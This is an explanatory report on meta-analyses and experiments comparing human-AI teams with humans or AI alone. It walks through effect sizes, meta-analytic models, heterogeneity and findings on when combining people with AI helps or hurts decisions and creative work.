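# When human-AI teams outperform humans or AI alone: the evidence from meta-analyses and key experiments

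## How to tell whether a human-AI team does better

Hospitals, courts and firms that use artificial intelligence (AI) can assign a task to a person, to an AI system, or to the two together. For example, a clinic can let a doctor classify a skin lesion, let an AI system classify it, or show the system's answer to the doctor before she decides. Researchers have compared these options in several hundred experiments. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, found in 2024 and 2026 that the combination on average does better than the person alone but worse than whichever of the two is better alone. Many people expect the combination to do best, since humans and machines often make different mistakes and each might catch the other's.

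Much of the practical interest in human-AI teams concerns human checkpoints, where a person must approve, change or reject a machine's output before it takes effect. Some laws require them. Most of the older evidence also concerns teams of roughly this kind. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) report that a human made the final decision, after input from the AI, in more than 95% of the systems they analysed. A checkpoint can keep someone accountable, but whether it also improves decisions is a separate question that experiments can answer.

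### Four comparisons

Vaccaro and colleagues define four outcomes in terms of the performance of the human alone (H), the AI alone (AI), and the two together (HAI). The right-hand column shows each outcome for a task on which the human alone gets 70% of cases right and the AI alone gets 80%.

| Outcome | Condition | Team score that meets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-AI synergy | HAI > max(H, AI) | above 80% |
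| Human augmentation | HAI > H | above 70% |
| AI augmentation | HAI > AI | above 80% |
| Negative synergy (below both) | HAI < min(H, AI) | below 70% |

Many papers call synergy "complementarity", and Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) note in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that the terms mean the same thing. The quantity max(H, AI) is the better-of-two baseline.

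The right comparison depends on the options available. If law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the task to AI alone, the choice is between a person with AI and a person without it, so human augmentation is the right test. An organisation that could use either one alone has little reason to combine them unless the team outperforms the better of the two, so it should test for synergy.

Neither test covers everything. Ferrario and colleagues point out that synergy is purely relative, so a poor human and a poor AI can achieve it by doing slightly less badly together, and that the definition doesn't account for the time and effort the improvement took. Average accuracy can also obscure the errors people care about most. In radiology or bail decisions, a person who prevents a few disastrous mistakes may be worth including even if she slightly lowers average accuracy.

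### Following the machine at the right times

The better-of-two baseline is an average over all the cases in an experiment, so it is lower than the score of an ideal judge who always knew which partner to believe. The gap between the two scores is how much synergy is possible.

If a person is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases, an AI is right on 80, and their errors are independent, then both are right on 56 cases and both are wrong on 6. Only the AI is right on 24, and only the person on 14. If the person keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it, the team's score depends on how she resolves the 38 disagreements. The team would score 94 if she resolved them all correctly and 80 if she always sided with the AI. To beat the AI alone, she has to pick the right answer in at least 25 of the 38.

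Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, so that she gives up a correct answer in some of the 14 cases. Under-reliance is rejecting the AI when it is right, in some of the 24. A team score of 77 means that she resolved 21 disagreements correctly and 17 incorrectly, but we can't tell from the score alone how many of the 17 were errors of each kind. The two errors need different remedies, because more scepticism reduces over-reliance but tends to make under-reliance worse.

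The same arithmetic shows that when the AI is the stronger partner, a team can achieve some human augmentation even if the person uses no judgement about when to trust the AI. Someone who scores 70 alone would score about 75 by tossing a coin whenever she and the AI disagreed.

In some real tasks, two people, or a person and a machine, can average their numerical estimates or arrive at an answer that neither had proposed, rather than choose between their two answers.

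### Why an experiment needs three arms

An arm of an experiment is a group of participants or cases that receives one treatment. To show synergy, an experiment needs a human-alone arm, an AI-alone arm and a combined arm. Suppose researchers run only the human-alone and combined arms and find scores of 70% and 77%. They have shown human augmentation, but they can't tell whether they have also found synergy. They have if the AI alone would have scored 65%, but if it would have scored 90%, involving the person lowered the score by 13 points.

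In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier studies of whether explaining an AI's predictions helps the people who use them. Many reported better team performance, but in all of them the AI alone was significantly more accurate than both the human alone and the team. If accuracy were the only concern, the best policy in each study would have been to let the AI decide alone.

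Only a minority of experiments test the human alone, the AI alone and the team. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled experiments on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. Of its 1,955 effect sizes comparing the team with the human alone, only 171 came with a result for the AI alone. These came from 54 of the 451 experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the 54 may differ systematically from the rest, so their results on synergy may not carry over.

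Studies that leave out an AI-alone arm do so partly out of habit, because researchers and journals have often assumed that the interesting question is whether AI helps people. Sometimes an AI-alone arm is also hard to run. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases an arrested person without a deposit or demands cash bail. The judge received an algorithm's risk scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen subset of hearings, but the study had no arm in which the algorithm decided.

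Scoring the decisions was also difficult because of the selective labels problem. Whether demanding cash was a mistake depends on how the person would have behaved if released without it, which nobody observes. Ben-Michael and colleagues showed that random assignment still reveals the difference in error rates between judges with and without the algorithm. For the algorithm alone, they could calculate only upper and lower limits on the difference. Such limits are sometimes narrow enough to be informative, but a third arm with observable outcomes allows a direct comparison.

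### Putting results on one scale

Experiments report percentages correct, minutes taken, or grades out of seven. To compare them, analysts convert each result into an effect size. The usual one, Cohen's d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores scatter around their average. Because d runs slightly too high in small samples, meta-analysts often prefer Hedges' g, which shrinks it a little. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the formula, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups:

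g = d × (1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9))

In the earlier example, the human scores 70%, the AI 80% and the team 77%. Suppose each group has 50 members (for the AI, scores on 50 sets of cases) and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The correction factor is 1 − 3/391, or about 0.992.

- Against the human alone, d = (77 − 70)/10 = 0.70, so g is about 0.69.
- Against the better of the two, d = (77 − 80)/10 = −0.30, so g is about −0.30.

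By the conventional labels, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, the team's gain over one baseline is medium to large and its loss against the other is fairly small, even though its answers are the same in both calculations. A paper that reports only the 0.69 is accurate, but readers would be wrong to take that figure as proof that the team was the best option.

The labels deserve little weight. Lakens calls them arbitrary and notes that an effect of 0.1 would matter a great deal if it were a reliable reduction in suicides. The value of g also depends on the scatter as well as the gain, so the same seven-point improvement gives a g of only 0.35 if the standard deviation is 20 points instead of 10. When lower is better, as with errors or time, analysts flip the sign so that a positive g always means the team did better.

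### What a meta-analysis does

Most meta-analyses take a weighted average of the effects found in separate experiments, as Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter in the handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. More precise experiments, which are usually the larger ones, get more weight. In the simplest version, each experiment's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in its estimate. If one experiment finds g = 0.6 with a standard error of 0.1, and another finds g = 0 with a standard error of 0.2, their weights are 100 and 25 and the pooled effect is 0.48. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.30 to 0.66. When such an interval excludes zero, researchers call the effect statistically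 significant.

This calculation assumes that both experiments measure the same true effect, which is hard to believe when some participants in this literature are doctors reading scans and others are students writing stories. A random-effects model instead assumes that the true effects vary around a mean. It adds this variance to each experiment's own error variance before setting the weights, which makes the weights more equal. If the true effects in the example had a standard deviation of 0.4, the weights would be roughly 5.9 and 5.0, and the pooled effect would drop to 0.32. Many experiments also yield several effect sizes because they test several treatments or measures. The models in both human-AI meta-analyses group these together so that they don't count as independent evidence.

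Heterogeneity is real variation between experiments, beyond what chance would produce. The statistic I-squared estimates the share of the variation in results that is due to heterogeneity. As a rough guide, Deeks and colleagues treat values of 75% and above as considerable heterogeneity, and Vaccaro and colleagues found values above 90% in both of their meta-analyses. Because I-squared is a share, it does not measure how far apart the true effects lie on the scale of g.

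For example, if the mean effect on synergy were −0.2 and the true effects followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 95% of them would fall between −1.2 and 0.8. Roughly a third would be above zero, so combining human and AI would improve performance in those settings despite reducing it on average. The confidence interval around the mean would not show this spread. It describes only the uncertainty about the mean, so it could be very narrow given enough experiments. Deeks and colleagues warn that readers commonly misunderstand this point, and they recommend reporting a prediction interval, which estimates the spread of the true effects.

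The pool of experiments may also be skewed by publication bias, which arises when successes are published more often than failures. Analysts look for it with a funnel plot, which sets each experiment's effect against its standard error. Results from small experiments should scatter widely and those from large ones narrowly, with the points falling evenly on both sides of the average. If small experiments with disappointing results are missing, one side looks thin. Cochrane advises against equating an asymmetric plot with publication bias, since small experiments can show larger effects for other reasons, such as weaker methods. Vaccaro and colleagues found significant asymmetry for human augmentation in both years and none for synergy. Leaving I-squared aside, the average gain over the human alone is therefore more likely to be somewhat inflated than the synergy estimate.

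### Why a moderator is not a cause

Analysts try to explain heterogeneity by looking for moderators, which are features of an experiment associated with larger or smaller effects. Task type is one moderator that matters for human-AI teams. In a decision task, the participant chooses among options or gives a number, as in diagnosing a disease or estimating a price. In a creation task, the participant produces something open-ended, such as a text or an image.

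If teams do better in experiments with creation tasks, the creative work may not be the reason. Within an experiment, researchers assign participants to the arms at random, so the arms differ only by chance and by treatment. But nobody assigns experiments to task types at random. Experiments with creation tasks may also have used newer AI systems, different participants or a different scoring method, and any of these could produce the difference.

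Deeks and colleagues illustrate confounding with bone marrow transplants for leukaemia. Success might be associated with the age of the sibling who donates the marrow, but siblings tend to be close in age, and the patient's age probably explains the association.

The human-AI experiments are confounded in a similar way. In the 2026 data, the AI alone clearly outperformed people in decision tasks, while the two performed about equally in creation tasks. A difference between the task types could therefore come from the nature of the work or from how well the AI performed relative to people. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each moderator in a separate regression, which cannot separate these influences, and they treat the results as hypotheses. A proper test of one would be an experiment that varies a single feature, such as the AI's accuracy, and keeps the task, participants and scoring the same.

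## The 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI teams scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two partners working alone. Malone, quoted in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, called this the study's most surprising result. Most of the AI systems were older kinds, such as image classifiers, rather than generative AI.

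### Finding the experiments

In July 2023 the three researchers searched three databases for abstracts that mentioned people, AI, some form of collaboration and an experiment. The search returned 5,126 papers. They then followed the citations to and from every paper that qualified. They kept 74 papers, which reported 106 experiments. These yielded 370 effect sizes, because many experiments tested several treatments or measured performance in several ways.

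To qualify, a paper had to report the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, plus the number of participants and the spread of their scores. This rule let the researchers calculate synergy for all 370 effect sizes, which they could not do in 2026. But it excludes tasks that either the human or the AI can't do alone, where combining them may be well worthwhile.

According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, the study's first manuscript reviewed only 25 papers and included the researchers' own experiments on writing web pages with GPT-3, an early language model. The referees wanted a wider review, and one asked which features of the experiments were associated with success. The researchers dropped their own experiments, widened the review and analysed those features.

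The researchers registered a plan for the review, but by the July search they already knew the results of the first 25 papers. The plan also didn't list the moderator that turned out to matter most, which was whether the human or the AI performed better alone.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, another group, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), recorded how each experiment in the same 74 papers worked. All 370 effect sizes came from laboratory or online settings, with a median of 30 cases per participant. For 236 effect sizes, participants saw the AI's output while deciding, and for another 114 they answered alone first and could then revise. Only two came from systems that acted by themselves unless the person vetoed the action.

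The results therefore mainly concern people who receive advice on a few dozen cases and then make the decision, as they did in more than 95% of the systems. The results provide little evidence about supervisors who watch a machine act and occasionally step in.

### Why the model has three levels

An ordinary random-effects model treats effect sizes as independent, which would be a mistake here because effect sizes from one experiment often share a human-alone group. If that group happens to do badly, every gain over it looks too large. According to Berger and colleagues, the beer-review task in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* supplied 12 effect sizes, so an ordinary model could count the same chance error 12 times.

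A three-level model avoids this by treating each effect size as a sum. For effect size i in experiment j:

g_ij = μ + u_j + v_ij + e_ij

- μ is the average effect across all experiments.
- u_j is the distance between experiment j's own average and μ.
- v_ij is the distance between this particular treatment or measure and the experiment's average.
- e_ij is sampling error, whose size depends on the number of participants.

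The model estimates how much u and v vary and weights the data accordingly. Extra effect sizes from the same experiment add little weight. The heterogeneity figures in the supplement to Vaccaro and colleagues imply a variance of about 0.90 for u, 0.29 for v and 0.03 for a typical e. An experiment with one effect size then has a variance of 0.90 + 0.29 + 0.03 = 1.22 around μ. With 12 effect sizes, only the last two terms are divided by 12, so the variance is 0.90 + 0.32/12, or about 0.93. Since the weight is one divided by the variance, the experiment with 12 effect sizes counts about 1.3 times as much as the experiment with one.

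The sum treats the sampling errors within an experiment as unrelated, but a shared human-alone group makes them correlated. The researchers therefore calculated their confidence intervals with a robust method, which estimates uncertainty from how much whole experiments differ from one another and doesn't require knowing how the errors within each experiment are related.

### The main result and a common misreading

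The supplement gives pooled effects for all four comparisons defined earlier:

| Team compared with | Pooled g | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The better of the two alone (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The human alone (human augmentation) | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The AI alone (AI augmentation) | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| The worse of the two alone | 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

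Readers could easily conclude from descriptions of the results that teams did worse than AI alone. *Humans and AI* (2024), the MIT Sloan press release, says that teams "didn't surpass the capabilities of AI systems operating on their own". *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the online psychology magazine In-Mind, goes further and describes a growing body of research in which teams often do worse than the AI would by itself. Even the 2024 paper says in its discussion that teams "performed worse than either the human alone or the AI alone", which could be read as worse than both.

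The table doesn't support that reading. It gives an estimated gain of 0.30 over the AI alone, with an interval that just includes zero. The gain isn't statistically significant, as the press release says, but that doesn't show a loss. The word "often" is fair, though teams did better than the AI alone slightly more often than they did worse: among the 315 effect sizes for decision tasks scored by accuracy, 165 favored the team and 150 favored the AI.

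A human-AI team can beat the AI on average and still fall short of the better of the two working alone, because the better partner changes from one experiment to the next. Suppose the human scores 70%, the AI 80% and the team 77% in one experiment, while in another the human scores 75%, the AI 60% and the team 74%. The team trails the AI by 3 points in the first experiment and leads it by 14 in the second, an average gain of 5.5 points. But it trails the better partner in both, by 3 points and 1 point, for an average loss of 2 points.

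So the −0.23 doesn't mean that replacing all these teams with AI would have raised performance. An organisation would have to find out, for each task, whether its people or its AI system did better alone, and then use only the better one.

### When the AI is the stronger partner

Vaccaro and colleagues tested about a dozen moderators. These are the synergy estimates for the most informative ones:

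| Experiments | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Human better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Published in 2020 | 68 | −0.56 | −0.90 to −0.21 |
| Published in 2021 | 107 | −0.47 | −0.76 to −0.18 |
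| Published in 2022 | 130 | 0.01 | −0.39 to 0.42 |
| Published in 2023 | 65 | 0.11 | −0.21 to 0.44 |

The largest contrast by far is between experiments in which the AI alone outperformed the human alone and those in which the human did better. When the human was better, adding the AI produced synergy, a gain of about half a standard deviation over the human alone. A separate model of these experiments gives a somewhat smaller gain, 0.39. When the AI was better, adding the human lowered performance by about half a standard deviation compared with the AI alone. The registered plan did not include this moderator, but that matters less than it might because a difference of a full standard deviation is very unlikely to have arisen by chance.

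Part of the pattern can be explained without psychology. As in the earlier coin-tossing example, a person who follows a stronger AI only some of the time does better than she would alone but worse than the AI. By the same logic, a strong human who sometimes follows a weak AI should do worse than she would alone. In these experiments strong humans improved, so they must have accepted good advice more readily than bad. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. They illustrate the idea with experiments on fake hotel reviews and bird photographs, but the meta-analysis doesn't test it.

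Human augmentation, the gain over the human alone, shows a different pattern. It was 0.74 when the AI was stronger and 0.40 when the human was stronger, so people gained most from AI in the experiments where the AI would have done better without them. In such cases, a clinic that must keep a doctor in charge benefits from giving the doctor AI, but a clinic that is free to choose would get better results from the AI alone.

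### Decisions, creative work and the year of publication

On average, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of humans or AI alone on decision tasks and better on creation tasks, and the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant. The gain on creation tasks is not significant on its own. It is based on only 34 effect sizes, and its confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48. This is thin evidence for the press release's confident claim that in many creative tasks, such as summarising social media posts or answering questions in a chat, the combination was often better than the best of humans or AI.

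The reason for the difference is also unclear. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that creative work combines parts that need human insight with routine filling-in that AI does well, so both can contribute. Their supplement also shows signs of the confounding with relative ability described earlier. In creation tasks, teams beat the AI alone by 1.07 and the human alone by only 0.52, so the humans were probably the stronger partner on average. In decision tasks, the gains were 0.22 over the AI and 0.65 over the human, which suggests that the AI was stronger. Teams may have had an advantage in creation tasks because the AI systems of the time were poor at them. If so, the advantage may not last once AI writes and designs as well as the participants do.

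Results varied across decision tasks. Synergy was −0.53 when participants chose between two options and −0.81 when they gave a number, but 0.11 (interval −0.17 to 0.39) when they picked from several categories. It was 0.07 for tasks with images and −1.08 for tasks with numerical data. The two numerical groups are small, with 24 effect sizes each, and the groupings probably overlap a good deal, since many of the tasks with several categories involved classifying images. Still, a rule such as "combine for creation, don't combine for decisions" oversimplifies these results.

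The yearly estimates rose from −0.56 in 2020 to roughly zero in 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues call this a potential sign of progress and wonder whether researchers had become better at designing experiments that bring out synergy.

The other comparisons suggest that the AI systems in the later experiments were probably weaker relative to the participants, which may explain the improvement. The teams' gain over humans alone hardly changed in the first three years (0.64, 0.60 and 0.58) and then rose to 0.81 in 2023. Their result against AI alone rose much more, from −0.21 and −0.11 in the first two years to 0.82 and 0.67 in the next two. The later tasks may have been harder. The improvement didn't continue. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found a synergy estimate of −0.35 in a newer and almost entirely different set of experiments.

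The effect also varied significantly with the type of AI. It averaged −0.02 for teams that worked with deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, and −0.59 for teams that worked with simpler statistical models. Another 65 effect sizes came from "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which researchers make up the AI's output to control its errors. These averaged −0.15, with a wide interval. Again, the differences between types of AI may be due to something else, such as whether the task involved images or tables of numbers.

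### Features that made no clear difference

Much of the research on AI advice has tried to improve it by explaining the AI's answer or showing how confident the AI is, but neither feature made a significant difference to synergy. Synergy was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them. It was less negative with displayed confidence (−0.12) than without it (−0.29), but that difference could easily be due to chance. The estimate was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts. It was −0.29 for crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, and −0.14 for other participants, which was not a significant difference.

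Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and confidence displays, and more on task type, the relative ability of humans and AI, and the division of labour. The first half of this advice goes slightly beyond the evidence, because an average effect near zero could mean that no kind of explanation works, or that some help and others mislead. Berger and colleagues argue from the same data that explanations may help when participants also learn the correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues also expect features to interact in ways that they had too few studies to detect.

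Only three experiments, with four effect sizes between them, divided the work between human and AI in advance. The average synergy was 0.22, but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a sizeable loss or a large gain.

### How sturdy the average is

The researchers repeated the analysis in several ways to see whether the −0.23 depended on particular data or choices:

- Without 11 outlying effect sizes, synergy was −0.25.
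- With effect sizes grouped by paper instead of by experiment, it was −0.22.
- Without the values that they had estimated, for example by reading them off graphs, it was −0.21.
- Leaving out one effect size, experiment or paper at a time gave results between −0.28 and −0.19, all of them statistically significant.

Human augmentation was just as stable and stayed between 0.60 and 0.66, so neither result depended on a single study. But these checks can't detect a flaw that most of the experiments share, because removing one study leaves the flaw in the others.

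Publication bias is one such flaw, though only the results for human augmentation show signs of it (p = 0.002 on Egger's test, which checks for an asymmetric funnel plot, against p = 0.44 for synergy). The researchers didn't adjust the 0.64 for augmentation, saying that the available corrections can overshoot. They add that if journals preferred success stories, the published record would overstate synergy, and the true average would be lower than −0.23. That is plausible, though some journals may also favor surprising findings that humans and AI do worse together.

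The bigger limitation is that the average is a poor guide to any one case. I-squared for synergy was 97.7%, with 73.8 percentage points from differences between experiments and 23.9 from differences between treatments or measures within the same experiment. The true effects had a total variance of 1.19, or a standard deviation of about 1.09, more than twice the spread in the invented example given earlier.

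These figures imply a prediction interval, which Vaccaro and colleagues don't report. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between −2.4 and 1.9, and about 42% are above zero. Similarly, in the decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 of the 315 effect sizes, or 44%, showed the team ahead of the better partner. If we know only that a new experiment resembles these, we should consider a loss only slightly more likely than a gain.

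The very large effects at both ends are somewhat suspect, because a modest difference in accuracy produces a very large g when everyone in an experiment scores about the same.

### Noise in the better-of-two baseline

There is also a statistical reason to expect the synergy estimate to be too low. Researchers measure the average performance of the human and of the AI, each with some chance error, and use the higher average as the baseline. Chance tends to have raised the higher average, so the baseline is too high on average, and a team that truly equals its better partner will tend to seem worse. The calculation that follows is this report's own, not Vaccaro and colleagues'.

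Suppose that the human and the AI are equally good, and that their measured averages have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard error. The higher of the two averages, which serves as the baseline, then exceeds the true value by 1/√π (about 0.56) standard errors on average. With n people in the human-alone arm and n sets of cases in the AI-alone arm, the standard error is 1/√n standard deviations. For n = 50 that is 0.14, so the baseline is too high by an average of 0.56 × 0.14, or about 0.08, standard deviations.

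The problem fades quickly when one partner is clearly better, because chance then rarely changes which of them comes out on top. For a true gap of δ standard deviations, and with θ = √(2/n), the average inflation is:

θ × φ(δ/θ) − δ × Φ(−δ/θ)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it. The formula gives these values, in standard deviations:

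| Size of each arm | No gap | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.02 | under 0.001 |
| 200 | 0.04 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

If human and AI had been exactly equal in every experiment, with 50 members in each arm, this would explain 0.08 of the −0.23, or about a third. To explain all of it, each arm would have needed only about six members.

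But the partners were usually far from equal. Where the AI was better alone, teams were 0.74 standard deviations ahead of the human and 0.53 behind the AI, so the two partners were roughly 1.3 apart. Where the human was better, the gap was about 1.8. These are averages, and some of the 370 comparisons must have been near-ties. If a quarter of them were exact ties and the rest had wide gaps, the inflation would average 0.02, less than a tenth of the estimated loss.

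This counts only the noise from having a limited number of participants. Some experiments measured accuracy on as few as 15 images and others on as many as 500, and the meta-analysis doesn't adjust for the difference. An AI system that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of about 10 percentage points on 15 images and about 2 points on 500. With only 15 images and a closely matched human and AI, the inflation could be well above 0.08. Some of it would cancel out, because an AI system that happens to do well on those 15 images also gives the team better advice. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, even noise of this size adds only about 0.03 when the gap between human and AI is 1.3 standard deviations.

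The correction is therefore worth making in a single experiment with a small sample and similar human and AI performance, but most of the −0.23 remains after it. Nor can an inflated baseline explain why results differed between experiments where humans outperformed the AI and those where the AI outperformed humans. It lowers the estimate in both groups, so the gain of 0.46 where humans were stronger would, if anything, be too small.

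### How the choice of tasks shapes the average

The mix of tasks has more influence on the result, and it depends on what researchers chose to study. The AI alone outperformed humans alone in 249 of the 370 effect sizes. The average effect was −0.54 in that group and 0.46 in the 121 where humans were better. Weighting these averages by group size gives (249 × −0.54 + 121 × 0.46) / 370, or −0.21, which is nearly the whole pooled effect. With the same averages but equal numbers in each group, the result would have been −0.04. If two-thirds of the effect sizes had come from tasks on which humans were better, it would have been about 0.13, a modest synergy.

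Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks, participants and ways of working in their data may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory. Nobody has a complete list of the tasks people do with AI, so researchers can't draw a representative sample or adjust the average to match real use. The group averages are therefore more useful than the pooled effect, though they also depend on which tasks researchers chose to study.

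In the Nature Human Behaviour review file, one referee thought that researchers tend to choose tasks that AI does well. The referee expected that as AI improved, teams would rarely beat the better partner on overall performance. As the arithmetic above shows, that could happen even if people became no worse at using advice, because each task on which AI overtakes people moves from the group where teams gained to the group where they lost.

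## The 2026 meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI

In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues published *AutoAnalysis*, a second meta-analysis that covers only experiments with generative AI. On average, human-AI teams scored 0.53 standard deviations above humans alone and 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the humans or the AI. AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks, found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The agents repeat this process on a schedule to add new experiments soon after publication, so the estimates on the project's website will change. The published estimates use data as of October 26, 2026.

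### How AI agents did the review

The researchers registered the eligibility rules, search strategy, coding scheme and main analyses before they ran the pipeline. To qualify, a paper had to be in English, appear in a peer-reviewed venue, and report an experiment in which people worked with a generative AI system, with scores for the human alone and for the team. It no longer had to report a score for the AI alone. The rules also excluded simple predictive models and "Wizard of Oz" set-ups, which had supplied almost half of the effect sizes in the 2024 meta-analysis.

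The review went through five steps:

1. **Starting set.** In June 2026 the researchers searched two databases and collected the studies cited in twelve earlier reviews. This gave 1,759 records.
2. **Following citations.** For every paper that passed the full review, an agent retrieved the papers it cited and the papers that cited it. Newly included papers became starting points for the next round. This gave 15,495 records.
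3. **Screening.** An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read the titles and abstracts and passed 2,403 of them, or 16%.
4. **Full review.** An agent running on GPT-6 Astra looked for a readable copy of each paper, read it and applied all the rules. It kept 420 papers, or 17%.
5. **Extraction.** The same model recorded the averages, standard deviations, group sizes and features of each experiment. This gave 1,955 effect sizes from 451 experiments.

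Two of these steps could skew the sample. The citation search started from twelve reviews, so it began in fields that already had them. Four of the reviews concern education, and the others are split between software, creativity, medicine and work in general. The reviewing agent could also read only papers it could find in full. It took papers published by the Association for Computing Machinery directly and searched the web for open-access copies of the rest, so it was more likely to miss papers behind a paywall. Neither problem would clearly bias the results upward or downward.

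### The averages compared with those of 2024

| | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human augmentation (g) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Same, without outliers | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Effect sizes for augmentation | 370, from 106 experiments | 1,955, from 451 experiments |
| Synergy (g) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Same, without outliers | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| Effect sizes for synergy | 370, from 106 experiments | 171, from 54 experiments |

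The synergy estimate is 0.12 lower in the 2026 meta-analysis, but chance could easily explain the difference. Judging by the two confidence intervals, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 0.35 to a rise of about 0.11.

Outliers affect the result more than they did in the 2024 meta-analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues flagged 8 of the 54 experiments because their effects differed significantly from the effects predicted from the other experiments. Dropping all eight shrinks the estimated loss by more than 40%, from 0.35 to 0.20, though it remains statistically significant (p = 0.004). The smaller estimate isn't necessarily better, because a test of this kind flags about one experiment in twenty even when nothing is wrong with the data.

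The two meta-analyses share almost no studies, so the second is close to an independent test of the first. If the 2024 loss had been a fluke of the 74 papers in that review, or specific to image classifiers and simple statistical models, it should have disappeared in the new data. But any flaw in the method would affect both meta-analyses, because the same three researchers used the same definitions, statistical model and better-of-two baseline. Noise in that baseline pushes both estimates down. A review by another group gives some support, though only for medicine. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone in experiments that tested both.

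### Did generative AI change the result?

There is no sign that generative AI made synergy more common on average, and the data make a large improvement unlikely. This is somewhat surprising, because a person can question a chatbot, ask it to revise its answer or give it part of the job, while most of the older systems only displayed a prediction.

It is harder to say why the average stayed negative. In 2024, the result depended heavily on who was better alone: teams lost 0.54 when the AI was stronger and gained 0.46 when the human was. Two quite different changes to those figures would each produce an average close to that of 2026:

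- Suppose that both group averages stayed the same but the AI was stronger in 81% of the comparisons, up from 67%. The average would be 0.81 × −0.54 + 0.19 × 0.46, or −0.35. In this case people use advice as well as before, but AI has overtaken them on more tasks.
- Suppose instead that the AI was still stronger in 67% of the comparisons, but that strong humans no longer gained anything from it. The average would be 0.67 × −0.54, or −0.36. In this case the mix of tasks is unchanged, and AI has stopped helping the people who are better than it.

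On the second possibility, Vaccaro and colleagues report that in the 2026 meta-analysis, teams outperformed humans alone by a wide margin when the AI was the stronger partner, but not when the human was (p = 0.007 for the difference). When the human is stronger, the human's own score is the better-of-two baseline, so human augmentation and synergy are the same quantity. Teams with a stronger human therefore did not achieve synergy by a wide margin either, though it is unclear whether they gained a little or nothing. The gain for stronger humans, the most encouraging finding of the 2024 meta-analysis, looks less secure for generative AI.

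### What went with larger and smaller effects

The 2024 meta-analysis found six features associated with synergy. The text of the 2026 paper confirms none of them for synergy, mostly because it reports these features only for human augmentation. In the table, a dash means the text gives no result.

| Feature | Synergy, 2024 | Synergy, 2026 | Human augmentation, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is better alone | Significant | – | Larger when the AI is better (p = 0.007) |
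| Decision or creation task | Significant | – | Indirect evidence only |
| Form of the answer | Significant | – | Significant (p < 0.001) |
| Type of data | Significant | – | Significant (p = 0.003) |
| Type of AI | Significant | Older types excluded | Older types excluded |
| Year of publication | Significant | – | – |
| Division of labour | Not significant | Higher with it (p = 0.031) | Larger with it (p = 0.005) |
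| Explanations | Not significant | – | Larger with them (p = 0.002) |
| Crowdworkers or others | Not significant | – | Smaller for crowdworkers (p < 0.001) |

The dash for task type matters most because the advantage of creation tasks was the 2024 finding that gave people the most hope for generative AI. On task type, the researchers report only that AI's lead over humans was larger in decision tasks, as described earlier, and that the extra augmentation from a stronger AI was concentrated in those tasks. Neither result shows whether teams achieved more synergy in creation tasks, so the 2024 finding has not yet been replicated.

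Division of labour, in which human and AI handle different parts of a task, is the only feature linked to synergy in the text of the 2026 meta-analysis. The 2024 estimate was in the same direction but came from just four effect sizes. The new result is still weak evidence. The researchers tested many features and did not correct for the number of tests. If ten features had no relation to synergy and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.031 or lower would be 27%. The analysis also included groups as small as three effect sizes from two experiments. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other ways, for example because researchers who plan a division have already worked out what each partner does well.

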